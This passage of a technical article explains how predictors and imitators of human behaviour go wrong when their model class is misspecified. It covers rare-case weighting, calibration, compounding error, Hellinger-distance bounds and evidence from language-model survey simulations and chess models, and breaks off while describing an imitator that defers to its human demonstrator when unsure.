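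The main difficulty is finding enough emergencies. If one case in 1,000 is an emergency, collecting 500 emergencies takes about 500,000 cases, which may mean pooling records from many nurses who behave differently. Drills are quicker, but a nurse who knows that an alarm is a drill may not respond as they would in a real emergency. A researcher can also ask nurses what they would do in a hypothetical case, but their answers may also differ from what they would really do.

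Rare cases are more useful when they are close to the point where the best choice changes. In the example with the two roads, Liu recommends collecting data for $x$ between 0 and 2 instead of over the whole range from 0 to 8, because the best choice changes near $x = 1$ and is already clear above 4. For the nurse, the corresponding cases are those in which it is unclear whether a patient needs a doctor. A hundred records of cardiac arrest would show that the nurse always calls a doctor for it, but not how ill a patient has to be before the nurse calls.

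Like weighting, extra data doesn't help if the models in the class can't use it. With equal numbers of routine cases and emergencies, the closest context-blind model would again assign calling a probability of about 49% in every case.

### Calibration within chosen groups

A predictor can also check its forecasts separately in groups that someone has chosen, such as emergencies, night shifts or patients under five. Within each group, the average forecast should match how often the nurse calls. In emergencies, the context-blind model forecasts a 2.1% chance of a call, but the nurse calls 95% of the time, so the model fails the check. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once.

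The simplest correction replaces the forecast in a failing group with the rate observed there. If the nurse has made the call in all ten emergencies so far, Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or 92%. The correction adds a new distinction to the model class, so it can remove an error that weighting could only move elsewhere. It doesn't make the forecasts worse in routine cases, and the predictor doesn't need to know how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary call.

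The correction needs data from each group. Estimating the nurse's call rate in emergencies to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 73 emergencies, or 73,000 cases in all. Checking more groups takes even more data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a case define over a million combinations, most of which would contain no cases. With many small groups, some will also fail the check by chance, and correcting those adds errors.

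A forecast can be calibrated across a group of cases and still contain errors that offset each other. Suppose 90% of emergencies are obvious and the nurse always calls, while the other 10% are subtle and the nurse calls half the time. A forecast of 95% in every emergency is calibrated overall but 45 points too high in the subtle cases. An imitator that uses this forecast would call in almost all of the subtle cases. That may be better than what the nurse does, but it isn't accurate imitation, and it could be a mistake if the nurse had good reasons not to call.

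### Knowing which cases matter

Importance weights, error penalties, targeted data and calibration groups all require someone to identify the important cases in advance. That is easy for cardiac arrests and much harder for a patient whose routine complaint is an early sign of something serious. The case also has to be identifiable when the choice arises. If the records label a case an emergency only after the patient has collapsed, a model can use that label in training but not when it decides whether to call.

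The method of Amortila and colleagues avoids the need to name the important cases, but it has other requirements. The data must still include some of those cases. If the nurse has never worked through a fire, there are no observations of fires to weight or to use in a calibration check. The predictor's forecasts in a fire then depend on the prior and on how its models extrapolate from the nurse's behavior in other situations. An imitator can also cause unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes, for example by leaving a patient untreated for longer than the nurse ever would.

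## Errors over long sequences of choices

A forecaster predicts each choice from the person's actual choices so far, whereas an imitator builds on its own earlier choices. Once the imitator makes a choice that the person would not have made, it may be in a situation that the person never faced, so the demonstrations contain little evidence about what to do next. For example, demonstrations by a careful driver may not show how to recover when the car drifts towards the edge of the road, because the driver never had to.

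Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each choice, and every choice after that mistake is also wrong. On average, it makes 0.5 wrong choices in a course of 10 and 37 in a course of 100. If each mistake affected only one choice, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic analysis by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, which found that the damage can grow like $\epsilon H^2$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the demonstrator's own contexts and $H$ is the horizon, the number of successive choices. In a method called DAgger, the demonstrator also gives advice in contexts that the imitator has reached. This reduces the damage to the order of $\epsilon H$ if single mistakes are easy to recover from.

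That analysis takes the error rate as given, but training determines the error rate. How well training controls it over long sequences of choices depends on whether the model class contains the demonstrator.

### The distance between two courses of action

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of a whole course of action $o$ when the demonstrator acts, and $Q(o)$ its probability when the imitator acts. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is

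$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_o \left(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2.$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 2 if no sequence of choices has positive probability under both. It never exceeds the KL divergence, and it stays finite when a model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, whereas the KL divergence becomes infinite.

Hellinger distance also limits how much worse the imitator's results can be. Suppose someone gives every course a score between 0 and 1. The average scores of demonstrator and imitator differ by at most $\frac12\sum_o|P(o)-Q(o)|$. Each term of this sum is $|\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q}|$ times $\sqrt{P}+\sqrt{Q}$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

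$$\frac12\sum_o |P-Q| \;\le\; \frac12\, D_H \sqrt{\sum_o \left(\sqrt{P}+\sqrt{Q}\right)^2} \;\le\; D_H,$$

because the sum under the root is at most 4. If $D_H^2$ is 0.0001, the average scores differ by at most 0.01, whatever the scoring rule. The limit is relative to the range of scores, though, so an extra 1% chance of a disaster is still possible.

A small error per choice can add up to a large one over a long sequence. The best ten-day model of the runner loses only 0.0055 nats per day, but an imitator using it sometimes stops after 11 or 13 straight days of running, which the runner never does. This happens about once every 240 days, so such a streak appears in about a third of 100-day imitations and about 98% of 1,000-day imitations.

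### No growth when the class contains the demonstrator

The usual way to train an imitator is maximum likelihood, which selects the single model with the lowest total log loss on the demonstrations. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a 2024 theorem by Foster, Block and Misra about the realizable case. With $n$ demonstrated courses and $N$ models, the selected model satisfies

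$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.0034, so average scores differ by at most 0.058. This is true whether each course has ten choices or ten thousand.

The log losses of the separate choices add up to the log loss of the whole course, so training treats each course as one observation and the horizon doesn't appear. The $\epsilon H^2$ result is consistent with this, because a fixed limit on the error of the whole course requires the average error per choice to shrink as courses get longer.

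A Bayesian mixture has a similar guarantee. By the realizable bound, its expected KL error averages at most $\ln(1/w)/n$ per course over $n$ courses, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. The average of $D_H^2$ is no larger. For a prior weight of one in a million and 10,000 courses, the bound is about 0.0014.

This argument assumes that the imitator updates its weights after each of its own choices as if the demonstrator had made them. This is equivalent to drawing one model from the posterior at the start and following it for the whole sequence. Cohen and colleagues' imitator updates its weights only when the demonstrator acts, so it can produce different sequences. If two models start with equal weight and give "yes" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, an imitator that updates on its own choices will choose mostly "yes" in some sequences and mostly "no" in others. An imitator with fixed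 weights will choose "yes" about half the time in every long sequence. The difference disappears once the posterior has settled on one model.

### How log loss can select a worse model

When the class doesn't contain the demonstrator, the error can grow with the horizon $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can select a model with $D_H^2$ of order $\varepsilon^2 H$ even when the class contains one with $D_H^2$ of at most $\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the selected model's $D_H^2$ is of order 0.1. The limit on the difference in average scores is then about 0.3 for the selected model, compared with 0.01 for the better one.

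Their proof uses a class of two models, and a simplified version shows how it works. An inspector checks batches of 1,000 items and passes or rejects each one. In an ordinary batch the inspector passes every item. One batch in 10,000 carries a recall notice, and the inspector rejects everything in it. The two models make different mistakes:

- **The routine model** is exact on ordinary batches but gives even odds for every item in a recalled batch.
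- **The recall model** is exact on recalled batches but has a 5% chance of rejecting the first item of an ordinary batch.

An imitator that follows the routine model departs from the inspector's behavior in one batch in 10,000 ($D_H^2 = 0.0002$), while one that follows the recall model does so in one batch in 20 ($D_H^2 = 0.05$). But the routine model loses 693 nats on each recalled batch, which averages 0.069 nats over all batches, while the recall model loses an average of 0.051. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the recall model once there is enough data.

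The routine model's imitation of a recalled batch has almost certainly made an error by the tenth item, but log loss adds 0.69 nats for each of the remaining 990. Hellinger distance counts the batch only once. Log loss arguably gives the rare cases too much weight here, although it gave them too little in the nurse example. But if mishandling a recalled batch is more than 500 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one item, the recall model is the better choice.

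Bayes' rule selects the same model. After 10,000 batches, there is a 63% chance that at least one recall has occurred, and a recall would put the recall model at least 180 nats ahead. After a million batches, the probability that it is ahead is more than 99%.

The error can't grow much faster than this unless some model gives very small probabilities to choices that happen. If the demonstrator's probability for a choice is never more than $W$ times any model's, the model selected by maximum likelihood has a $D_H^2$ at most of order $H \ln W$ times the best model's, plus a term that shrinks with more data. An unlucky sample can still make the result much worse. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce that risk by training on several separate parts of the data and comparing the resulting models on the rest. Without a limit like $W$, maximum likelihood can select a model with a large error even when another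 model in the class is almost perfect.

### Scoring whole courses

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the growth. Rohatgi and colleagues use a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator, which compares models in pairs. In a comparison of $\nu$ with $\nu'$, each demonstrated course $o$ adds

$$\tau\!\left(\frac{\nu(o)}{\nu'(o)}\right), \qquad \tau(r) = \frac{1-\sqrt{r}}{1+\sqrt{r}},$$

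to the total for $\nu$. This is positive if $\nu'$ gave the course more probability, and it always lies between −1 and 1. The method picks the model whose highest total against any rival is lowest.

In the inspection example, a recalled batch now adds 1 to the routine model's total instead of 693, and each ordinary batch subtracts 0.013. The average is −0.013 per batch, so the routine model is selected by a wide margin. In general, the selected model's $D_H^2$ is at most a constant times that of the best model, plus a term that shrinks as $1/n$. Neither the constant nor the added term depends on the horizon. The constant in the proof is 68, so the guarantee is an improvement only for fairly long courses.

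This is easy to compute for a short list of models but impractical for a large class, because the method has to search for a model and its strongest rival at the same time, and the score no longer splits into separate terms for each choice.

Fitting an average of the models can also help if it averages their forecasts for whole sequences of choices, treating each batch as one observation, as the PrO posterior could. In large samples, the best such average puts only 0.2% of its weight on the recall model, which is still enough to reduce the loss on a recalled batch from 693 nats to about 6. An imitator that draws one model per batch from this average behaves differently from the inspector in about one batch in 5,000. If the predictor instead averages the forecasts for each item, the best weight on the recall model is 91%, and the imitator wrongly rejects the first item in about one ordinary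 batch in 22.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no objective that adds up losses over single choices can avoid growth in proportion to $H$, even with unlimited data. Their theorem covers methods that must return a member of the class and that fit a separate rule for each step, using only the demonstrator's behavior up to that step.

In the proof, the demonstrator always follows the same secret sequence of $H$ zeros and ones. Each course begins with a random string of the same length, which the demonstrator ignores. Every rule contains a guess at the whole secret sequence. The rule for a given step acts correctly if its guess is right up to that step, but it fails whenever the random string equals the guess. The best imitator uses the correct sequence at every step and therefore fails on only one string. A learner that fits the steps in order has no information about later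 digits, so each new digit has an even chance of contradicting its current guess. It ends up with about $H/2$ different guesses and fails whenever the random string equals one of them.

There are $2^H$ possible strings, so both imitators almost never fail when $H$ is large. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger example as an open question. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a Bayesian mixture, whose forecasts usually lie outside the class. Without the restriction to the class, a learner with unlimited data could copy the demonstrator's probabilities.

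### What extra computing time can buy

Rohatgi and colleagues studied whether a different kind of algorithm could still be both fast and accurate, using autoregressive linear models. These models multiply known features of the history by adjustable weights and turn the totals into probabilities. Maximum likelihood is fast for these models. If the weighted totals are bounded, adding the paper's cross-validation step keeps the error to at most order $H$ times the best model's.

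They prove that when there are at least as many features as steps, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the worst-case factor to $e^{(\ln H)^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c > 0$. That expression grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so their result doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$.

The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography, learning parities with noise, is hard. The problem is to find a secret subset of bit positions from random strings of bits, each labeled by whether the bits in those positions contain an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues spread each label over $H$ choices, so that each choice is close to a coin toss but all of them together reveal whether the number is odd. An imitator that came close enough to the demonstrator would also solve the parity problem.

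Unlike the result about step-by-step losses, this one covers predictors outside the class, so it applies to any Bayesian mixture that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that people's behavior is this hard to learn. It also doesn't cover learners that can read the demonstrator's exact probabilities, which is possible when the demonstrator is another model but not when it is a person.

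For yes-or-no choices, more computing time can reduce the factor. One algorithm groups successive choices into blocks of $K$, learns each block as a unit with a version of the ρ-estimator, and gets a factor of order $H/K$. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed $K$, but the time rises steeply as $K$ grows. With $K = H^{1/3}$, the factor is of order $H^{2/3}$ and the running time is roughly $e^{H^{2/3}}$. For $H = 1{,}000$ choices, this would reduce the factor from 1,000 to 100 but would take about $10^{43}$ operations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

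### Learning from the imitator's own attempts

An imitator can try something and get feedback from the demonstrator, instead of using only fixed demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues studied when this "online" learning helps, with language models as both demonstrators and imitators. In their version, the imitator produces a complete response and then receives the probability that the demonstrator assigns to it.

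In the first experiments, the demonstrator was a further-trained version of the imitator's starting model, which made the problem realizable. On arithmetic puzzles and math problems, training on fixed demonstrations matched the demonstrator's performance, and online learning was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrator was outside the imitator's model class, training on fixed demonstrations fell well short.

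The disadvantage of fixed demonstrations can appear even when $H = 1$, so it need not come from compounding. Suppose a person adds up bills mentally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise uses a calculator, and the imitator can use a calculator but can't do mental arithmetic. Then only one demonstration in 1,000 shows anything the imitator can copy. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, with $n$ demonstrations and $N$ policies, any method that learns from fixed demonstrations falls short of perfect performance by at least the order of $C\ln N/n$, up to a maximum of order one. $C$ is the probability that the best available policy gives a response divided by the probability that the demonstrator gives it, for the response where this ratio is largest. It is about 1,000 in the example and 1 in the realizable case with a perfect demonstrator.

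An online imitator could try the calculator right away and learn that the demonstrator sometimes uses one too. But this feedback can mislead the imitator, because the demonstrator may care about style as well as success. The theorem about online learning therefore requires that preferences for things like style don't make a less successful policy look better than a more successful one, among the policies the imitator can follow.

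Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with random points in a plane, where a point succeeds if its height is at least zero. The demonstrator's points follow a normal distribution centered two units to the left and two units up. If the imitator can move its center only up and down, the closest match has the same height as the demonstrator's center and succeeds 97.7% of the time. If it can move only along the diagonal where height equals horizontal position, the closest match is at the origin and succeeds 50% of the time. Minimizing ordinary log loss would give the same two centers, because KL divergence is symmetric for normal distributions with the same spread, so the example doesn't show an advantage of learning online.

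There is also some evidence from real models. A small model improved from 25.0% to 32.8% on competition math problems when it learned online from one demonstrator, but only to 27.1% when it learned from another. The estimated limit on the model's shortfall was lower for the better demonstrator, as the theory predicts.

These results concern success at a task, while Hellinger guarantees cover every possible scoring rule and can overstate the error under a particular one. In one comparison, the success rates of a large model and its imitator differed by only 5.5 percentage points, although their response lengths alone showed that the total variation distance between them, $\frac12\sum_o|P-Q|$, was at least 30%. The total variation distance matters if the goal is to reproduce a person's behavior as a whole. People usually can't report how probable a given response was, so this form of online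 learning would be hard to use with a human demonstrator.

### When a learner's acts change the closest model

Online learning creates another problem for a misspecified class. The closest model depends on how often each context occurs, and a learner that acts can change those frequencies. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, analyze Bayesian learners that choose the act with the best expected payoff under their current beliefs. If such a learner takes act $x$ with frequency $\sigma(x)$, its beliefs concentrate on the models that minimize

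$$K(\sigma,\nu) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\bigl(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\nu(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $\mu(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the true probabilities of what follows $x$. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behavior that is optimal under some belief in the models that are closest given that same behavior.

In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that average sales equal $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values are $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, which are outside these ranges.

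If the seller always charges 2, the closest model is $40 - 3 \times \text{price}$. It correctly predicts sales of 34 at that price, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, which would bring in 100 instead of 68, so the seller switches to the higher price. Every model that fits sales at the higher price predicts more revenue at 2, so the seller switches back. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that the two prices bring in the same amount.

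Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many acts and outcomes, under mild conditions on the models. They also prove that if behavior converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but behavior may never converge. For learners with two possible acts, *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves under further assumptions that the frequency of each act converges to an equilibrium with probability one, although the learner can still switch between the acts forever.

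These theorems don't apply directly to an imitator, which copies choices instead of maximizing a payoff, but its beliefs can cycle for the same reason. Suppose an imitator works alongside the nurse and learns from a random sample of cases that the nurse still handles. It follows either the context-blind model or the cautious one, whichever has more weight. The cautious model fits better if more than about 1.4 cases in 1,000 are emergencies. Suppose the imitator's early calls keep emergencies at 1 in 1,000 when it follows the cautious model, but emergencies rise to 2 in 1,000 when it follows the context-blind one. Following either model then produces data that favor the other, so the imitator keeps switching however much data it has. In the long run, it follows the context-blind model in about 43% of cases.

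## Evidence from trained predictors of human behavior

Researchers can check whether language models, chess programs and models of laboratory choices, all trained on records of what people did, make the errors that the theory describes. Most of these systems keep a single setting of their parameters, which training adjusts step by step to lower the log loss, and none is an exact Bayesian mixture. With enough data and successful training, though, the setting should end up close to the one with the smallest KL divergence, where a posterior over the same class would usually concentrate too.

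The theory also suggests that a system trained only on log loss should tend to spread its probability too widely, because log loss hardly penalizes a model for allowing things that people never do. Later training, or a different way of choosing answers, can have the opposite effect.

### Text from a known source

Nobody knows the true probability that a person would write a given sentence, so researchers usually can't check a language model's probabilities directly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using text generated by a language model. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They then sampled new sentences from it, whose exact probabilities they could compute. They trained other models on a million of these sentences and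 tested them on 500,000 more.

The trained models gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so some shortfall is inevitable, and where the missing probability went is more informative. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, such as swapping or deleting words, and found that a trained model gave heavily edited sentences too much probability. This resembles the predicted error of putting probability on acts a person would never perform.

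Some of the learners had the same architecture as the source, so one of their possible settings reproduces it, and the error can't be blamed on a class that was too small. After about five passes through the data, one such learner gave the training sentences almost exactly the right probability but still underestimated the probability of new ones, which suggests it had too little data. With 30 million training sentences, the error fell at first and then leveled off above zero. An exact mixture would eventually remove the error in this realizable case, so the remaining error probably came from the training procedure or was shrinking too slowly to notice. This kind of error can therefore arise without misspecification, but the study doesn't test what misspecification adds.

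Those models were tiny by current standards, but much larger ones also spread probability too widely. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs that people had written. If a model matched the human writers exactly, its average log loss on its own continuations (its entropy) would equal its average log loss on the human-written ones. The models' entropy was higher, and the gap grew as the continuations got longer.

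Larger models hardly narrowed the gap for ordinary text. In the newer model families, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so reducing it tenfold would take a model about 50 million times as large. For programs the power was −0.35, so the same reduction would take a model about 700 times as large. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified case in which a model goes wrong after producing any word that appeared only once in its training data. After $m$ training words, the probability of producing such a word falls in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $\alpha$ measures how steeply frequencies drop from common words to rare ones. For ordinary text $\alpha$ is about 1, which predicts almost no improvement. For programs it is 1.5, which predicts a power of −0.33.

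This explanation concerns a shortage of data about rare events, which can occur with any model class. The theory of the closest model describes the error that remains with unlimited data, and on ordinary text these models may never get near that limit. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a similar weakness outside human behavior, in language models that generate graphs. On one data set, the model ranked common patterns almost correctly by frequency (a correlation of 0.91) but did much worse on rare ones (0.42), some of which it never produced.

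### Simulated survey answers

Researchers who simulate surveys usually describe a person to an instruction-tuned language model and ask it a question. Nobody has fitted the model to the people in the survey, so there is no reason to expect it to be the member of its class that is closest to them.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished data from 2010, in which 52 South Koreans in their twenties said what instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. The researchers gave ten language models these people's profiles and the same promotions. People declined to buy anything about 5% of the time, but four of the models never declined. Fitting a model to these answers by log loss would prevent this, because even a model that ignored both the person and the promotion would give declining a probability of about 5%.

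The models also did badly at predicting how many packs people would buy. Moon and colleagues measured how many packs, on average, the simulated answers would have to change by to match the human distribution. The best model scored 1.47. Using the pooled human answers for every promotion scored 0.64, while predicting only the average human quantity for each promotion scored 2.67. Eight of the ten models fell between these two baselines, which suggests that their answers were too concentrated. The pooled answers are a demanding baseline because they come from the same people the models had to predict. Yet several models beat that baseline at predicting brand choice, so the excess concentration depends on the question.

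Results from laboratory experiments are similar. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran 11 models through nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. One of the best models reproduced the original statistical result in seven of the nine, but the simulated answers often lacked the spread, extremes and multiple peaks of the human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that large replication projects found simulated effects to be larger on average than human ones.

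Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half assessed variance, and that most of those reported less variance than in people. They also show results from a number-guessing game in which GPT-4 picked the most popular human numbers, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Free-text answers can also vary less than people's. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), language models and people described how drone operators should handle their data. The models' answers covered more themes but resembled each other more, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35 for people. Only 11% of the models' answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of people's.

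There are exceptions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a test of 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey, in which the models' answers had higher entropy than people's. The models' answers also depended on the order of the options, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that correcting for order and labeling makes the probabilities of the options more equal. A simulation could therefore have a realistic spread because the model is answering almost at random.

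Different models also give very different distributions. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked language models how likely a traveler was to choose each of 300 airports. Llama models of different sizes gave the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. The study doesn't compare the forecasts with real travelers' choices, but forecasts that differ this much can't all be accurate.

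### An error that more simulated people don't remove

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested 11 models on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions to a company's stock collapse. They measured error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. When the models had no information about the respondents, their errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.83.

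The researchers then gave the models full profiles and increased the number of simulated people. The error fell quickly but leveled off above zero after 50 to 100 people. When they instead drew more real people from the same survey, the error kept falling towards zero. Adding simulated people averages out random error, but it can't remove an error that the simulations share.

This leveling off is weak evidence of a misspecified class, although it resembles the permanent error such a class would produce. It occurs as the number of simulated people grows, while the theory concerns growth in the amount of training data. Any fixed predictor with a biased average forecast would level off in the same way, whether the bias came from a small model class, poor training or too little information.

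In one example that shows which answers disappeared, a large Qwen model predicted people's views on immigration, first from 12.5% of the available profile facts and then from 25%.

| Answer | People | Model, 12.5% of facts | Model, 25% of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
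| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

With more facts, the model predicted more individual answers correctly, but the total variation distance rose from 0.20 to 0.22. The two rarest answers were already too rare in the simulation and became rarer still. The most common answer was also too rare, so rarity doesn't fully explain the error. In the stock-collapse task, about 9% of simulated people had the least common reaction, compared with 6% of real people.

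A simulator's accuracy can improve while its distribution of answers gets worse, because always giving the most common answer maximizes accuracy. Suppose 70% of people with a certain profile say "yes" and the rest say "no". A simulator that always says "yes" for them is right 70% of the time but leaves out the minority. One that samples "yes" with a probability of 0.7 reproduces the minority but is right only 58% of the time.

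More informative profiles can reduce this problem. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people had more diverse attitudes to retirement when their profiles included real survey answers as well as demographic facts. But missing information doesn't have to narrow the spread, since sampling from an accurate forecast for each profile would still give the right overall distribution.

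### Chess moves and laboratory choices

Chess is closer to the setting of the theory, because researchers can train a model directly on huge numbers of human choices. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, trained a model on 169 million online games to predict the next move from the position and both players' ratings. It predicted 53% of moves correctly, compared with 51% for the best version of its predecessor, Maia. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best earlier version, a reduction in log loss of about 0.14 nats per move.

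Tang and colleagues also separated the moves by quality, a rough proxy for rarity. All the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. Maia-2 usually assigned a higher probability to the move actually played than an earlier Maia model did, and the improvement was clearest for errors and blunders. Maia-2 therefore lowered its average loss without getting worse at predicting mistakes.

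Lower accuracy on rare moves doesn't show that a model has their probabilities wrong. If players make a particular blunder 5% of the time, an exact model gives it a probability of 5%, but never predicts it if it always picks the most likely move. A better test would take the moves the model gives a 5% probability and count how often people play them, with a separate count for positions where a mistake loses the game. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which introduces a model called Allie, also uses overall accuracy as its main measure. Allie predicts resignations too, which are rare and end the game, but no earlier engine modeled them, so there was no baseline for comparison.

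A predictor can be accurate overall and still miss a particular human habit. Chess players tend to overlook good backward moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's recommendations with those of Leela, an engine that plays to win. Maia tended to choose captures and checks, as people do, but it didn't avoid backward moves more than Leela did. The study doesn't establish whether Maia's model class can't represent this habit or training failed to find it.

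Outside chess, a 2025 language model called Centaur was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses its results on a task in which some people plan ahead and others mostly repeat whatever recently earned a reward. Centaur's average log loss was 0.51 nats, compared with 0.69 for giving two options even odds. When Centaur performed the task by itself, its behavior had two peaks, one for each strategy, as in people. A class limited to a single peak would have had to merge them, like the model of the driver who swerves left or right, but a more flexible class avoided that error in this case.

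Critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities. Such flexibility is a problem for explanation, but for prediction it makes it more likely that some model in the class is close to the truth. It doesn't guarantee good forecasts in situations unlike the training experiments.

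### Separating the causes

The chess study provides the clearest evidence about the choice of class. When Tang and colleagues trained the new architecture on the data available to the old Maia, accuracy rose by 1.35 percentage points. Adding the rest of the data raised it by another 0.5 points, so the new architecture helped more than the extra data. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the new architecture could also learn from games between players of unequal strength, which the old one couldn't use.

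Poor optimization is harder to identify in studies of people because nobody knows the lowest loss a given model class could reach. When the source of the text is known, as in the 2022 experiments with GPT-2, researchers can rule out that the class is too small, but they still can't easily tell failed optimization from slow learning.

Cao and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. Some of the largest models went from too much entropy to too little. This could explain why simulated survey answers are often too narrow even though base models spread their probability too widely. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence about mixtures that learn by log loss alone.

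Instruction tuning doesn't narrow every kind of choice, however. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Across 360 combinations of settings, instruction tuning raised the first contributions but had no detectable effect on their spread. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, widened the spread. Even so, the models' contributions stayed level or rose from round to round, while people's fell.

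How researchers ask for an answer also affects how closely a model matches people. In the noodle study, asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions less like people's, and more structured reasoning made them less similar still. In the experiments on business decisions, reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others, while adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings helped more consistently. The theory of the closest model doesn't cover these effects, because they concern how a simulator turns its probabilities into answers.

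Training on survey data brings a language model closer to the setting of the theory, and *Probable but Not Valid* cites studies in which this training made the predicted distributions closer to those of real groups. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which neither such training nor descriptions of the respondents reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. A simulator can match the share of people who give each answer and still combine the answers in ways that people rarely do. If training scores each answer without the person's other answers as context, the model wouldn't learn these correlations even if it fit the data perfectly, however large the model class.

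## Asking the person when the models disagree

An ordinary imitator acts on its forecast even when it knows very little. Cohen and colleagues designed one that hands the choice back to the demonstrator when it is unsure, meaning whenever its leading models disagree. Most theory of imitation assumes that the learner can start again after each attempt, but this imitator gets no restarts, so it has to avoid serious mistakes while it is still learning.

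### How the imitator chooses

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It computes posterior weights from the choices the demonstrator has made so far and ranks the models by weight.
2. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer sets α in advance to a small number. At most 1/α models can pass this test, and we can call them the trusted models.
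3. It gives each act the lowest probability that any trusted model gives it.
4. It picks an act with these probabilities. If the trusted models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Write $T_t$ for the trusted models at step $t$. The imitator's own probability for act $a$ and its probability of asking are

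$$\pi(a\mid x_{<t}) = \min_{\nu\in T_t}\nu(a\mid x_{<t}),\qquad \theta_t = 1-\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_{<t}).$$

Suppose two trusted models give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7. The imitator then answers "yes" with probability 0.4, answers "no" with probability 0.3, and asks the person with probability 0.3. With two options, the chance of asking is the gap between the highest and lowest "yes" probabilities.

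### What the theorems promise

The theorems assume that the class contains an exact model μ of the demonstrator, with prior weight $w_\mu$. The first result is that μ stays among the trusted models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w_\mu$. For a prior weight of one in a million and $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, this lower bound is 99%.

If the demonstrator's choices come from μ, each choice multiplies a rival's odds against μ by a factor whose expected value is at most 1. The reciprocal of μ's posterior weight starts at $1/w_\mu$, and its expected value therefore never rises above that. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the reciprocal ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w_\mu$. If it never does, μ's weight stays above α, which is enough to keep μ trusted.

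The second result limits the questions:

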